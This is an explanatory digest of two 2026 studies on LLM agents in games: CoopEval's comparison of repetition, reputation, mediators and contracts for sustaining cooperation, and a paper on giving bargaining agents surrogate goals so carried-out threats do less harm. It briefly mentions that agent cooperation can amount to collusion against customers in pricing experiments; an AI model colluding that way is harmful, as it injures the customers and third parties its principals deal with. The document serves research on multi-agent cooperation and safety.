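*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with three other ways to give players a reason to cooperate. It tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's record. With mediation, players could let a mediator choose their moves under a plan they knew in advance. Contracts set payments between players based on their moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

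In the table, 0% means that players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% what they would if everyone cooperated. The second column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to models that scored better:

| | All six models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 32% | not tested |
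| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records too** | 23% | not tested |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Repetition worked nearly as well as contracts once the less cooperative models had become rare, so its weaker result in the mixed population was due partly to those models and partly to the mechanism itself. Reputation did badly partly because the models didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected.

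A contract can combine reward and punishment without any later retaliation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could require a player who defects on a cooperator to give that partner 2.5 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 2.5 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore the better move whatever the partner does, even in a single round. Because the transfer is immediate, neither player has to decide when to stop punishing. But someone has to enforce the contract, and agents from different companies may have nobody they both trust to do that.

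These scores measure how much cooperation each mechanism sustained, but not how quickly agents recovered from a conflict. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation can be collusion against others, as it is against customers in the pricing experiments.

### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage when an agent carries out a failed threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she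 loses $100 but Bob's business is unharmed.

This works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent will respond to both threats in the same way. She also has no reason to switch, since both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat, although this could backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

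The researchers tested the idea in 101 scenarios with older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Describing the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (additional training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

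The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, the method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. With the simple prompt, the change was just over 5 points when the models reasoned first and more than 10 when they didn't.

Each scenario contained one threat, which the agent could only give in to or refuse, so the results don't show what would happen in an ongoing conflict. An agent that cares about burned money as much as real harm may have as much reason to retaliate when Alice burns money as when she does real harm. If it retaliates by harming Alice's business, and Alice has given her own agent no surrogate goal, the conflict could continue with only Bob protected.
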